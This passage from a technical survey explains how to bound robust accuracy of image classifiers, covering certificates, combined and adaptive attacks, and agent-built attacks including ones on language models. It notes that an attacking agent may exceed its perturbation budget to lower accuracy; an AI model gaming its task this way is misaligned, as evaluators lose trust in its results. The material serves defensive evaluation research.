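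The width alone can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to improve one end at a time. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) improved the lower end in *Certified geometric robustness*, for one of DeepG's MNIST networks and rotations of up to 30°. Their faster version of DeepG certified 86 of 98 correctly classified digits when it split the range into 6° intervals. With 1° intervals, it certified all 98, in 0.4 seconds per digit. The original random attack fooled the network on none of its test digits, so the apparent uncertainty of 12 points came entirely from the proof.

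Improving the upper end requires a better attack. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies classifiers that label many randomly transformed copies of a picture and return the most likely answer. If that answer leads by enough, no transformation within the budget can change it. Against ImageNet rotations of up to 30°, the model had 30.4% certified accuracy and 37.8% accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 models from the same paper with a 2,000-point grid. The table gives accuracy in percent.

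| Transformation | Certified (Li and colleagues) | Original attack | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 10° | 70.6 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| Rotation, up to 30° | 63.6 | 69.4 | 66.4 |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 58.8 | 67.0 | 63.4 |

For rotations of up to 30°, the grid seems to narrow the interval from 5.8 points to 2.8, which would mean the attack caused at least half of the original width. This conclusion is tentative because the certificates cover only the version of the model that averages over random copies, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they attacked that version. The clean accuracy they measured also differed from the published figures by about a point.

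GeoRobust produces its own lower bound, but the bound is an estimate, not a certificate. GeoRobust assumes that the loss is nowhere steeper than the steepest slope it has measured so far, so a steeper stretch between two tested points would make the bound wrong. On a ResNet-50 with rotation, shifts and scaling combined, the attack left 54.0% accuracy and the estimated lower bound was 31.1%. Proofs like those of Li and colleagues are statistical and can also be wrong, but the evaluator chooses the probability of error, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1%.

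Keeping the results for each picture shows which ones are undecided, and only those need a longer attack or a finer proof. It also helps catch errors, because if an attack fools the model on a certified picture, either the proof has a bug or the attack has left the perturbation set. This check works only if the proof and the attack use the same transformation, including how they interpolate between pixels and fill in empty corners.

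No similar bound is available for most of ImageNet-UA. The certificates above cover transformations with only a few parameters, and they are slow to prove on large networks. DeepG needed 1,652 seconds per image for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, even with rotations of only 2°. Splitting the range into short intervals worked well for one angle, but it is infeasible for a warp field with 100,352 numbers.

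### Independent attackers

Without a proof, an evaluator can look for a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy by combining several searches, as AutoAttack does. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three L∞ searches on a defense by Mustafa and colleagues. Accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD, and 0.71% under FAB. FAB's advantage was predictable from the planted examples, because PGD and APGD missed more of them as the test became harder, while FAB still found them all.

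Comparing two searches picture by picture also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one search fools a model on 50 pictures and another on 40, with 30 in common, so together they have found 60. The first search found 30 of the second one's 40, or 75%. If it finds 75% of all vulnerable pictures, there are about 67 of them, and the two searches missed about 7. This estimate assumes that the searches succeed independently. Most searches struggle with the same difficult pictures, so the real number missed is probably higher, and the estimate is worthless if both searches use the same blocked gradient.

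Adding more standard attacks may not help against an unusual defense. An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defense works, like the attack above that took the detector into account. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Each defense requires expert work, and success depends on the expert's ingenuity, so an unbroken defense may just be one that nobody has studied closely.

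Benchmarks can help evaluators choose a good starting point. *AttackBench* (2024) runs gradient attacks on a range of robust and ordinary models under the same conditions and ranks the attacks by an "optimality" score, which is higher for attacks that fool the model with the smallest changes and few queries. The ranking compares attacks with one another, so even the top one may be far from the true optimum. An attack's average rank is also weak evidence of how it will do on a model with an unusual defense.

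AI agents may greatly reduce the work needed to build adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the description and code of a defense and asked them to produce images that fool it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from published research and 24 that teachers rewrote as exercises. In March 2025, the best agent on the research implementations broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what they can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and proposes automated attack research as the minimum standard for evaluating defenses.

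An agent's success is easy to verify, because anyone can run the model on the images it produced. The evaluator still has to check that the images stay within the perturbation budget, since an agent that aims only to lower the model's accuracy may exceed it. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence about the defense's robustness. Getting a defense to run can also be difficult. Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code but, after a few hours of work on each, could run the defenses from only 46.

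For held-out attacks, researchers could give an agent the transformation, its budget and the model, and ask it to write a better search over the same latent variables. This would test the search without changing the perturbation set.

### Which checks catch which failures

The checks differ most in whether they can detect faulty projection. Wu and colleagues projected a point whose correct destination they knew, and found that the projected Sinkhorn attack pulled it inward. A planted example near the edge of the budget should also have exposed the fault, since the attack could hardly reach that region. Running the attack with more steps or more random starts would not have exposed it.

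The table shows what each check would probably have caught. "Limit" means the check can rule out a large optimization gap but can't show that one exists or what caused it.

| Check | Local maxima | Steps too short | Faulty projection | Blocked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps of the same size | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| More random starts | Often | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
| Fine grid, for a few latent variables | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
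| Projecting a point with a known destination | No | No | Yes | No |
| Planted example at the edge of the budget | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the final layer causes the problem |
| Certificate | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| A different kind of search | Often | Yes, with suitable step sizes | Yes, with a correct projection | Yes, if it avoids the blocked gradient |
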